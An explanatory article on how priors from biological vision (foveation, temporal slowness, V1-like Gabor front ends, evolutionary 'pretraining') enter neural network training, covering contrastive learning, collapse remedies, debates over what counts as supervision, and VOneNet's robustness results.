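# Priors from Biological Vision in the Training of Neural Networks

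## Terms and background: priors, supervision and the human eye

An artificial neural network for vision uses a long series of simple arithmetic operations to turn the pixel values of an image into an output, such as the name of an object. These operations depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds in examples, measures how far each output is from a target, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Large networks can fit almost any set of examples, even meaningless ones, so a network's behavior on new images depends heavily on which of the many possible fits training reaches.

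Human and animal vision has a version of the same problem and handles it by assuming that an object stays the same object when it moves or the light changes, that the current scene resembles the scene a moment ago, and that what lies at the centre of gaze usually matters more than what lies at the edge. Evolution built some of these assumptions into the visual system, and others come from regularities in what the eye receives over a lifetime. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have been turning them into training signals for neural networks, partly to build better models of the brain and partly to get networks that need less human labelling.

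### Why a learner needs assumptions

An inductive bias, or prior, is anything that makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. The word "bias" is not a criticism here, because a learner needs some bias to learn at all.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with three observations. Input 4 gives output 4, input 8 gives 8, and input 11 gives 11. Asked what input 0 gives, most people answer 0, on the rule that the output equals the input. But the curve x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) runs through the same three points, since the added product is zero at each of them, and its value at x = 0 is −352. Multiplying the product by a constant changes nothing at the three points but can move the value at 0 to any number. In the paper's finite version, which uses whole numbers from 0 to 18 and arithmetic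 that wraps round like a clock's, about 288 quintillion functions agree with the three observations. They split evenly over the 19 possible answers for input 0.

Under the no free lunch theorem, which Wolpert proved in 1996, every learning method gets an average of 50% of unseen items right across all possible ways of sorting items into two classes.

The practical importance of the no free lunch theorem is debatable. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the theorem averages over every conceivable labelling, and that nearly all of these are patternless noise. Real datasets have structure, and a short computer program can often capture much of it. The paper also reports that networks designed for images prefer correct labels to random ones even on data with no spatial structure, such as tables of airline delays reshaped into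 pictures. So a fairly general preference for simple patterns is useful across very different kinds of data. The theorem shows that some preference is necessary but not how specialised it must be, which is the main question about priors taken from biology.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that evolution had a head start in acquiring good assumptions, because molecules form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones. To show why experience alone would not have been enough, they imagine a population in which each creature is wired to compute one fixed function and dies if it answers the day's input wrongly. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor answers those three correctly. But if the founding population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets through the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

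Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, treats prior knowledge as a form of supervision and concludes that no animal or machine learns without supervision. In machine learning, "supervised" usually means trained on labels that people supplied. Here it is more useful to count as supervision any signal that indicates how a network's output should change, whether or not a person labelled the data.

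### The eye and the ventral stream

The human retina samples the visual scene very unevenly. According to Hussey, Hadyniak and Johnston (2022), in *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina*, it has about 4.6 million cones, the cells responsible for sharp daytime and colour vision. Their density peaks at around 200,000 per square millimetre in the fovea, a small pit at the centre of gaze. It falls to 20,000 one millimetre away and to about 2,000 far out in the periphery. The wiring increases the difference. A cone in the fovea has an almost dedicated connection towards the brain, while a single output cell in the periphery may pool the signals of 10 to 30 cones. The central fovea makes up about 0.01% of the retina but takes up 8–10% of the visual cortex.

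So acuity is high only in roughly the central two degrees of the visual field, and people compensate by moving their eyes. A saccade is a fast jump of the eye. The review *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* gives the usual figures of about three saccades a second, each lasting 20–50 milliseconds, with steady fixations of 200–300 milliseconds in between. The brain largely suppresses visual processing during a saccade. The visual system therefore receives a series of small, sharp samples in blurry surroundings, unlike a training photograph, which is evenly sharp throughout.

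Visual signals pass from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head. The ventral stream, which supports object recognition, is the chain of brain areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, put the first wave of activity in IT at about 100 milliseconds after an image appears, with each area lagging the one before by about 10 milliseconds. Cells in V1 respond to simple local features such as the orientation of a bar. Cells further along the stream respond to larger regions of the visual field and to more complex features, as *Evaluating Integration Strategies for Visuo-Haptic Object Recognition* summarises.

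This chain has to identify objects that almost never produce the same pattern on the retina twice, because their position, distance, angle, lighting and background all vary. Neurons in IT have what DiCarlo and colleagues call tolerance, meaning that a neuron that fires more for one object than for another still does so when the objects move, change size or stand in different light, even though the strength of its firing changes. A weighted sum of the responses of a few hundred such neurons is enough to identify an object, and the same weights still work when the object shifts by three degrees or doubles in size. Tolerance seems to build up along the chain. *View-invariant object representation in anterior and posterior inferotemporal cortex* (Okamura, Fukano and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier recordings in which single cells in the front part of IT tolerated changes of viewing angle and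 cells in the back part did not.

Most of this evidence comes from monkeys, and *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* disputes that human recognition follows the same orderly hierarchy. The dispute matters less for engineering than for neuroscience, since a training signal based on the hierarchy can work even if the human brain isn't organized that way.

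### Four places where a prior can enter

A prior can enter training through the architecture, the wiring that a designer fixes before training starts. The best-known example is convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image. A prior can also enter through the data. Researchers can choose images that resemble what an eye receives, for instance by cropping video around the point of gaze, and they can choose the order, for instance by starting with blurred images and sharpening them later. Another route is augmentation, a random change to a training image, such as a crop, a flip or a colour shift, that leaves the object recognisable. Finally, the objective, the formula that training minimises, can encode slowness, the assumption that what matters in a scene, such as which object is present, changes more slowly than the pixels. It does this by penalising a network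 whose output jumps between neighbouring video frames.

These places overlap in practice. In *Time to Augment Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Aubret, Ernst and colleagues (2022) simulate an infant turning a toy in its hands, and use two successive views of the toy where other researchers use two altered copies of a photograph. They call this a time-based augmentation, though it could also count as a choice of data or of objective. A more practical difference is how binding the prior is. Further training cannot change a frozen, hand-built first layer, but enough contrary evidence can outweigh a tendency that came only from the data.

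### Learning from positive pairs

A representation is the list of numbers a network computes for an input, which later tasks use. Self-supervised learning trains a network with a target computed from the data rather than from human labels. Its most common form in this field relies on positive pairs, which are pairs of inputs whose representations the training objective makes more similar.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith et al., 2020) introduced SimCLR, a simple form of contrastive learning. The program draws a batch of N images and makes two altered copies of each, using random crops, colour shifts and blur. A network called the encoder turns each copy into a representation, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns that into a shorter vector. The program compares these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors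 pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair and should have high similarity. The other 2(N − 1) copies in the batch are negatives and should have low similarity to both. With 8,192 images in a batch, there are 16,382 negatives for each positive pair. After training, the researchers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

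The formula that turns these similarities into one number to minimise goes by the name InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) coined in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They treat the task as a multiple-choice question: one candidate is the true partner, the rest are random draws, and the loss is low when the network assigns the true partner a high probability. For a positive with similarity p and k negatives with similarities n₁ to nₖ, it reads:

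loss = −ln [ e^(p/τ) ÷ ( e^(p/τ) + e^(n₁/τ) + … + e^(nₖ/τ) ) ]

Here τ is the temperature, a positive number that the researcher sets to control how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The original 2018 version scored candidates with a learned product. Chen and colleagues used the cosine version above under a different name, and *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that "InfoNCE" in recent work usually refers to this version.

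For example, if the temperature is 0.5 and the similarities are 0.9 for the positive and 0.1 and 0.0 for two negatives, dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives about 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00. The positive accounts for 6.05 of the total of 8.27, or 73%, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the positive's similarity were only 0.1, as it might be early in training, the three terms would be 1.22, 1.22 and 1.00, the positive's share would drop to 35%, and the loss would rise to about 1.04. Giving all three candidates equal probability would produce a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, so the network would be doing only slightly better than chance.

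The slope of the loss is the supervision, because it determines how each vector should move. Chen and colleagues derive that the loss pulls a vector towards its partner with strength (1 − the partner's share) ÷ τ and pushes it away from each negative with strength (that negative's share) ÷ τ. In the example, the pull is 0.54 when the partner's similarity to the vector is 0.9, and 1.29 when it is 0.1. The push is strongest from the negative most similar to the vector.

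The prior is in the choice of pairs, since nothing in this formula is specific to vision. Pairing two differently coloured copies of a photograph treats colour as irrelevant, and pairing two frames a second apart treats whatever changed in that second as irrelevant too.

### Invariance and equivariance

Pulling pairs together pushes a network towards invariance, which means that the representation stays the same when the input is transformed. If f is the network and T the transformation, say a shift of ten pixels to the right, then f(T(x)) = f(x). Equivariance means that the representation changes predictably, so f(T(x)) = M(f(x)) for some fixed rule M. For example, an equivariant network might represent horizontal position with one number that rises by the same amount with every ten-pixel shift.

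Invariance makes recognition easier but discards information. A network fully invariant to colour cannot sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. The brain's representation of objects is apparently not fully invariant. DiCarlo and colleagues stress that the population of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex conveys an object's position, size and pose along with its identity, all of which a simple weighted sum can read out, and that individual neurons therefore do not need to be invariant.

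### Collapse and its remedies

A network that outputs the same list of numbers, or representation, for every image is completely invariant but useless. This failure is called collapse. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove that such a network reaches a loss of exactly zero, the best possible, when the objective only pulls pairs together. In milder forms of collapse, the representations vary along only a few of their many dimensions.

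Negatives are the oldest of the three usual remedies. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) traces them to work by Bromley and colleagues in 1993 and Chopra and colleagues in 2005. A collapsed network gives the partner and the negatives the same score, so its InfoNCE loss is ln(k + 1), which is 1.10 in the example above and worse than either of the two cases. But a network that has already collapsed gets no signal to recover, because when all vectors coincide, the pull and the pushes point along the same line and cancel exactly. Giakoumoglou and colleagues therefore argue that the resistance to collapse fades as representations grow alike. In their experiments, a contrastive objective with no further safeguard reached 51.6% accuracy, against 55.0% with an explicit term that spreads the representations out. They used a very small network and a small dataset, so the size of that gap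 may not carry over to other settings.

A second remedy replaces negatives with two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's output for the other member of the pair. The teacher does not learn from the loss. Instead, after each step its weights become m times their old value plus (1 − m) times the student's, with m just below 1, so it follows the student slowly. It is only partly clear why this prevents collapse. Giakoumoglou and colleagues show that if the student settles on a fixed set of weights, the teacher converges to the same weights, so the teacher alone does not guarantee that collapse is avoided in the long run. The slow update does help during training: in experiments on speech, *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) reports instability and collapse after switching it off. Many systems combine the two remedies,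 including the one Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) use in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* to train on video from head-mounted cameras.

The remaining approach spreads the representations out directly. VICReg (2022) requires every dimension to vary by at least a set amount across a batch and penalises dimensions that duplicate each other. LeJEPA (2025) pushes the batch towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. In *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026) train a second network to estimate the direction in which the representations become denser, then move them the opposite way. They also show that the approaches are related, because the most spread-out arrangement of fixed-length vectors is an even covering of a sphere, which they link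 to contrastive learning with negatives.

The remedy is a nuisance variable in tests of a prior, because a gain from a new kind of pair might depend on it. Aubret and colleagues therefore run their comparisons with one method from each family.

### The linear probe

The standard way to evaluate a representation is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the trained network, compute representations for a labelled dataset, and train a classifier that can only take weighted sums of the numbers in them. The classifier's accuracy measures what the representation contains in an easily readable form. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, matching a standard network trained on the labels from the start. Neuroscientists apply much the same test to the brain when they identify objects from weighted sums of IT responses.

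A linear probe can miss information that is present in a representation but not linearly separable. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on recorded speech without labels, then trained classifiers on its frozen representation to identify which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. A linear probe reached 64.6% accuracy. A classifier with one additional layer reached 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network trained with labels throughout.

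## The argument that all learning, animal and machine, is supervised

Hernandez-Garcia used "supervision" in the broad sense in 2020, when he argued against a comparison common in machine-learning papers. According to this comparison, a child can recognise giraffes after seeing one picture, while a network needs thousands of labelled photographs, so researchers should look for methods that need as little supervision as children do. He thinks the comparison is wrong about children, and that this mistake has confused people about networks too.

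### What animals learn from

He first argues that animals generalise beyond their experience less than people assume. Humans are very good at recognising faces but much worse when the faces are upside down, which he attributes to how rarely people see inverted faces. Recognition of ordinary objects also suffers when the viewing angle is unfamiliar. People can learn to recognise new examples of Greebles, a family of objects invented for the laboratory, from different viewpoints, but only after a good deal of training. They then use the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that normally responds to faces.

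The Greebles are better evidence than the faces because experimenters controlled how much practice people had with them, whereas the trouble with inverted faces might come from a face system that is partly inborn. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) cites work in which monkeys raised without seeing a face preferred faces at first sight.

Hernandez-Garcia then lists the teaching signals that a growing animal receives. Parents point at things and name them, and children learn umbrella terms such as "dog" well before the names of breeds. Young zebra finches learn to sing from an adult female's reactions as well as by imitation. A child learning to balance or grasp finds out at once whether the attempt worked. Adults seek supervision, as when they look up a foreign word instead of waiting to infer its meaning. He also counts the slow change of sensory input as a teaching signal, because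 the input at one moment roughly predicts the input at the next.

Last, he follows Zador in describing evolution as a pre-trained model, with natural selection as the supervisory signal. Evolution supplies abilities that need no experience but also limits what an animal can learn, so people who train laboratory animals have to fit the task to the species. On this view, training a network from random weights is more like evolution than like an adult learning a new concept, because the network, unlike the child with the giraffe picture, starts from nothing.

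### The same argument for networks

For machines, Hernandez-Garcia relies on the no free lunch theorem and on a later result about disentangled representations, in which each number tracks one factor that varies in the images, such as an object's position or size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that networks cannot learn such representations without labels unless there are inductive biases on both the models and the data. Many researchers had hoped that unlabelled images alone would be enough.

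Suppose, for example, that a program draws discs whose position p and size s vary independently, each following the same bell curve centred on zero. The quantities u = (p + s)/√2 and v = (p − s)/√2 then also vary independently and follow that bell curve. A second program could draw u and v at random, work out p and s from them, and produce the same distribution of images, so someone who sees only the images cannot tell which program made them. But moving a disc without resizing it changes both u and v, so a representation that perfectly disentangles p and s mixes u and v together. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a smooth distribution, and there are always infinitely many such remixings.

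Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real images might have structure that rules out most of the remixings, so they also ran a large test. They trained more than 12,000 networks, covering six methods, six settings of each, 50 random starting points and seven image collections whose true factors were known. The starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no way to pick out the well-disentangled networks without looking at the true factors, and the better-disentangled ones did not need fewer examples to learn later tasks. They excluded video because a researcher can assume something about how one frame relates to the next. That assumption is one of the signals on Hernandez-Garcia's list.

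He concludes that purely unsupervised learning is an illusion. Even the classical methods assume something, such as that the sources of a signal are independent or that nearby points belong together. The newer self-supervised tasks contain more human knowledge. Researchers rotate a photograph and train the network to predict the angle, or remove the colour and train it to put the colour back. These targets are easy to compute, but a person decided that they were worth predicting. Other tasks train the network to treat two altered copies of a photograph as the same, and a person has chosen alterations that don't stop human observers from recognising the image.

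Hernandez-Garcia regards much of the vocabulary as branding. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave a keynote on "predictive learning" in 2016 and presented similar ideas in 2019 as "self-supervised learning". Hernandez-Garcia also points out that a standard textbook already counts learning as supervised when a program collects the targets automatically.

He recommends "more supervision, and not less". Networks trained only to classify often pick up accidental cues that separate the categories in the training photographs but not elsewhere. He argues that classification alone leaves too many solutions open, and he would add further training signals, including some taken from human perception.

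### Mice that learned without a reward

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, tested how much of visual learning in mice depends on explicit teaching. Each mouse ran on a floating ball, with its head held still, through virtual corridors shown on screens. The walls carried textures cropped from photographs, typically leaves in one corridor and circles in the other. In the task group, a sound played at a random point in each corridor, but water became available after it in only one of them. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation of water in the rewarded corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar time but never received water there. A third group, also unrewarded, saw only gratings (striped patterns).

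The researchers made 89 recordings from 19 mice, each covering about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons in the visual cortex. For every neuron, they took the difference between its average responses in the two corridors and divided it by the average of the two standard deviations. They counted a neuron as selective if the result was at least 0.3 in either direction.

In a group of visual areas beyond V1, towards the middle of the brain, the share of selective neurons rose in both the task mice (P = 0.007) and the unrewarded mice (P = 0.0003). P is the chance of so large a difference if nothing had really changed. The share did not rise significantly in the mice that saw gratings (P = 0.32), so time in virtual reality was not enough to produce the increase. In V1, the share hardly changed in any group.

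A harder test used a second crop of the leaf photograph, which never brought water. The task mice licked there at first but stopped after about a week of training. By then, more neurons in the same middle areas responded differently to the two leaf crops than in untrained mice. The same was true of the unrewarded mice, for whom the difference between the crops had no consequences.

One change did depend on reward. In visual areas towards the front, some neurons became active in the rewarded corridor and stopped firing when the water arrived, as if predicting it. The number of these neurons grew in the task mice (P = 0.007) but not in the unrewarded ones (P = 0.71).

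They also tested whether the unrewarded learning helped mice learn a task later. Eleven new mice spent ten days running past natural textures without reward, seven ran past gratings, and five had no such experience. All 23 then trained on a simplified version of the task for five days. The texture group did better than the group with no pretraining on the first two days (P = 0.005 and 0.006), but the gap had gone by the fifth (P = 0.58). The texture group's advantage over the gratings group was significant only on the second day (P = 0.035), so some of the head start may come from being used to the apparatus. The behavioural result is weaker than the neural one because the groups were small and the researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

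All this is consistent with Hernandez-Garcia's definition. An unrewarded mouse in a leafy corridor still receives a coherent, slowly changing stream of images, which he counts as a signal, and it was born with a visual cortex that evolution had shaped. But most of the change in the study happened with neither task nor reward, which is evidence against giving naming, social cues and reward as much weight as the input, at least for the visual cortex of adult mice.

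Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, reach a similar view of human babies by elimination. Before about eight months, babies know very few words and can do very little, so they cannot learn much from names or from the results of their actions. But they may see a new object every ten seconds or so for ten waking hours, or 3,600 a day. They propose that babies spend this period on self-supervised learning and connect the results to words and actions later. They acknowledge that macaques are helpless for a shorter time yet seem to end up with quite similar visual representations, which is a difficulty for this hypothesis.

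### Whether the word still means anything

If running past wallpaper counts as supervised learning, it is hard to think of any learning that doesn't, and the term no longer distinguishes one kind of learning from another. Zhong and colleagues needed a narrower sense of the term to describe their experiment, which removed one kind of signal and left the rest.

Engineers also have practical reasons to keep the distinction, since methods differ in whether people must label the data and in what the targets teach the network. The survey *Self-supervised Learning* (2020) classifies self-supervised learning as unsupervised because nobody has to label anything by hand. *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering* (2026) argues that class labels train a network to tell classes apart and little else, whereas self-supervised tasks make it learn about image structure,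 context and changes in the environment.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), uses "supervision" in the narrowest sense, in which someone shows the learner the right output. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature," he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). Animals, he says, see what happens and what follows from their own actions, but nobody gives a squirrel examples of correct behaviour. Hernandez-Garcia would call many of those events supervision, so up to this point the two disagree mostly about what the word means.

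Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton disagree about how much humans learn from one another. Hernandez-Garcia quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that people learn more from other people than from any other source. When Patel objected that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal and make it safe to eat, Sutton agreed, but called such imitation a small thing on top of prediction and trial and error. The mouse result fits Sutton's emphasis better, though mice are a poor guide to how much human children learn from being taught.

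The broad definition of supervision is useful because it raises the question of what guides learning when there are no labels. Locatello and colleagues showed that the data alone don't determine what a network learns, although the word "unsupervised" suggests that they do. A researcher who gives up labels has to choose some other signal or assumption, and choosing it well is most of the work. Hernandez-Garcia himself asks for a proper taxonomy of these signals, which would restore the distinctions that his critics find missing.

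Counting prior knowledge as supervision blurs an important distinction between a network's wiring and signals about what its output should be. Convolution, for example, is part of the wiring and gives no such signal. The impossibility results show that learning requires some prior, but that prior could be entirely in the wiring. So they do not prove that all learning is supervised, unless wiring counts as supervision by definition.

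### Evolution and the size of the genome

Hernandez-Garcia takes the idea of evolution as pretraining from Zador, but Zador was interested in wiring and concludes that most animal behaviour does not come from learning of any kind. A colt walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species dig like their biological parents. Zador also denies that children rely mainly on supervised learning to categorise objects. A child would have to ask a question every second for months to match the ten million labelled examples used to train one question-answering system. He calls evolution's signal reinforcement, because the number of offspring measures how well the whole animal did and does not specify a correct output.

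His best-known argument concerns capacity. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds less than one gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or about 10¹⁴ in total. Naming one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so its genome could hold such a list. A mammal's genome can only contain rules for wiring, and Zador suggests that this "genomic bottleneck" favours rules general enough to be useful in many situations.

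Zador's group later tested the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They trained a small "genomic" network that takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the weights of a much larger network. They alternated between training the large network on a task and training the small one to reproduce its weights. When the genomic network was 322 times smaller than the large one, the large network it produced classified handwritten digits with 94% accuracy before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. On small colour photographs, a network produced with 92-fold compression reached 76%, compared with 89% for a fully trained one.

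Results were mixed on whether compression extracts generally useful features. A network built from the digit "genome" learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from random weights. In transfer from photographs to house numbers, the compressed version did as well as copying all the weights, and it did better when the researchers transferred only the first two layers. The last two layers transferred badly. Compression also gave networks a better start but did not make them learn faster afterwards.

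Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, found the reverse. Shuvaev and colleagues had passed learned weights back into the genome, which they admit is biologically unrealistic. Midler and Pan Vazquez instead scored each network after brief training and let the best ones pass on the weights they had before training, with random changes. After 2,000 generations on a pole-balancing task, the networks were no better at birth than untrained ones. But on a task of matching items to their attributes, 4,000 generations cut the later training needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. The problems were small, and each lineage had evolved on the task it was then trained on. Still, the two experiments suggest that "pretraining" covers two separate benefits, competence at birth and speed of learning, and that simulated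 evolution can produce either without the other.

Later writers have mostly accepted Zador's arithmetic and asked what it rules out. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) argues that an organism transmits the mechanism that generates a network, which takes far less information than transmitting the network itself. Development also adds information. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes how the brain first grows too many connections and then prunes the weaker ones. Compact rules can also encode abilities. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) reviews work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who produced networks with inborn motor control by evolving only the connection probabilities between cell types. The capacity argument therefore rules out inheriting a full list of connections, but leaves open how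 much an animal knows at birth.

It also leaves engineers with the problem of finding good rules. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison in October 2025, is hesitant to take inspiration from brains because nobody trains AI systems by evolution. Hernandez-Garcia's answer to this kind of worry is that researchers can use neuroscience as a shortcut, measuring what evolution built and copying it into a network, for example by giving the first layers the properties of primary visual cortex.

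## Building the first stage of visual cortex into a network

Engineers were copying visual cortex long before anyone described this as a shortcut past evolution. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and found two main kinds. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge at a particular orientation and position. A complex cell also prefers one orientation but keeps responding when the bar shifts a little. They suggested that a simple cell adds up signals from earlier cells whose receptive fields (the patches of the visual field they respond to) lie in a row, and that a complex cell adds up signals from simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. *Representation Learning in Sensory Cortex* traces fifty years of hierarchical models back to this proposal.

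Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, published in 1980, was an early network modelled on visual cortex. It alternated layers of "S-cells", which detected a pattern at one position, with layers of "C-cells", which responded if any of several neighbouring S-cells did. All S-cells of one type used the same weights. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with a similar layout on labelled handwritten digits, and this design became the convolutional network.

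### What weight sharing assumes

A filter in a convolutional layer is a small grid of weights. The program lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, adds the products, then moves the grid along and repeats.

A layer needs far fewer adjustable numbers when it uses small filters and shares them across the image. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, used a first layer of 32 filters, each 9 by 9 pixels, on greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each filter has 81 weights and one adjustable constant, so the layer has 32 × 82 = 2,624 adjustable numbers. It would need about 2.7 million if each of the 1,024 positions in the image had its own 32 filters, and about 33.6 million if every output also took input from every pixel.

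A convolutional layer needs few parameters because it relies on two assumptions. The first is that nearby pixels are more strongly related than distant ones. The second is that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere, so the layer uses the same weights at every position. This makes the layer equivariant to shifts, meaning that its output moves with the image, except at the edges. Lindsey and colleagues found that a version without shared weights had too many parameters to train from scratch, so they had to start from a trained convolutional network.

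The visual system doesn't follow the second assumption closely. Grill-Spector, Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *The functional neuroanatomy of face perception*, point out that receptive fields are smallest at the centre of gaze and grow roughly in proportion to distance from it, while a convolutional layer uses one filter size throughout. They suggest that the brain, with limited space and energy, gives up sharpness elsewhere to see more sharply at the centre.

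### VOneNet, a network with a fixed V1

Convolution fixes how a layer applies its filters, but the weights are still learned. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, fixed the weights too. They had compared 30 image-recognition networks on how well their internal responses predicted the firing of 102 neurons in macaque V1, and on how well they withstood white-box attacks. These attacks use full access to a network's weights to compute the tiny pixel changes that do most to cause an error. The two measures correlated at 0.85. Correlation doesn't show that resembling V1 makes a network robust, so they built a V1 model into the front of some networks and tested the resulting VOneNets.

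The first step is a bank of Gabor filters, the standard model of simple cells. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) ÷ 2σ²) × cos(2πu ÷ λ + φ)

Here u and v are the coordinates x and y rotated to the filter's orientation, λ is the width of one full stripe cycle, φ shifts the stripes within the patch, and σ and γ set the patch's size and shape. VOneNet has 512 channels, each with an orientation, stripe width, size and shape drawn at random from distributions that earlier studies measured in primate V1. Each filter sees only one of the image's three colour channels.

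The next step imitates simple and complex cells. For the 256 simple channels, the program replaces negative outputs with zero. For each of the 256 complex channels, it takes two Gabor filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, squares their outputs and adds the squares. If the stripes in the image have strength A and position p, the two outputs are roughly A cos p and A sin p, so their squares add up to about A² whatever p is. The channel therefore responds to the stripes regardless of exactly where they fall.

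A real neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same image is shown, with a variance about equal to the average number. To imitate this, the researchers next scaled the channels to match V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds, when the average response is 0.324 spikes, and added random noise with a variance equal to each unit's activation. At the average response, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is larger than the signal. The noise is present during both training and use.

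A small trained layer then combines the 512 channels into the number that an ordinary network takes as input. The rest is a standard network, ResNet50 in the main experiments, which the researchers trained on ImageNet in the usual way. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Corrupted" images have everyday damage such as blur, fog or graininess, and "attacked" is the average accuracy over six mild white-box attacks.

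| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| ResNet50 with the V1 front end | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| ResNet50 trained on attacked images | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| ResNet50 trained on noisy and restyled images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |

The network's accuracy under attack rises sharply without training on attacked images, a method that lowers clean accuracy far more. The gain on corrupted images is only 1.2 points. The paper's headline figure is an 18-point improvement in the average of accuracy on attacked and corrupted images, but about 17.4 of those points come from the attacks. The table also shows that accuracy on clean images falls by 3.9 points, which contradicts the description in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) of the front end as sacrificing no clean performance.

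### Which component matters

Dapello and colleagues then retrained the network with one component removed or altered at a time. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points and slightly raised it on clean and corrupted images. The next largest drop under attack, 4.5 points, came from removing the complex cells. Removing the simple cells mainly lowered accuracy on corrupted images, by 4.8 points.

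Without the noise, the network with the V1 front end is about 20.5% accurate under attack, only four points better than plain ResNet50. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet50 after its first block gives less than half of the full improvement across attacks and corruptions, so the filters and the noise improve robustness much more together than separately.

Noise can make a network look robust simply by confusing the attacking program, so Dapello and colleagues tested for this. Their attack averaged ten noisy samples at every step, and stronger attacks eventually drove accuracy to zero, as they should if the attack is working. When they switched the noise off during the attack, the network kept more than half of its gain, apparently because training with noise had pushed the later layers towards more robust features. The published meta-review from NeurIPS, which accepted the paper,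 still notes some concern among reviewers about how the paper assessed robustness, and describes the gain on image distortions as marginal.

It is less clear that the biological detail matters. Drawing the Gabor parameters evenly from their biological ranges, instead of in the proportions found in primates, raised accuracy under attack by 0.4 points, contrary to the theory, and lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 points. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion from tests on Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark of 64-pixel images. The two results may be compatible if the proportions matter mostly for corruption. A bigger problem for the theory is that VOneNet predicts V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, while its robustness differs enormously. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves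 the correlation that started the project unexplained.

### Whether the gains held

*Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) retrained a slightly modified VOneNet, which reached 50.5% accuracy under the same set of mild attacks, against 16.4% for ResNet50. This is not an independent replication, because Marques also worked on the original VOneNet paper. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255, which most people would probably not notice, accuracy fell to 1.2% for VOneNet and 0.2% for ResNet50.

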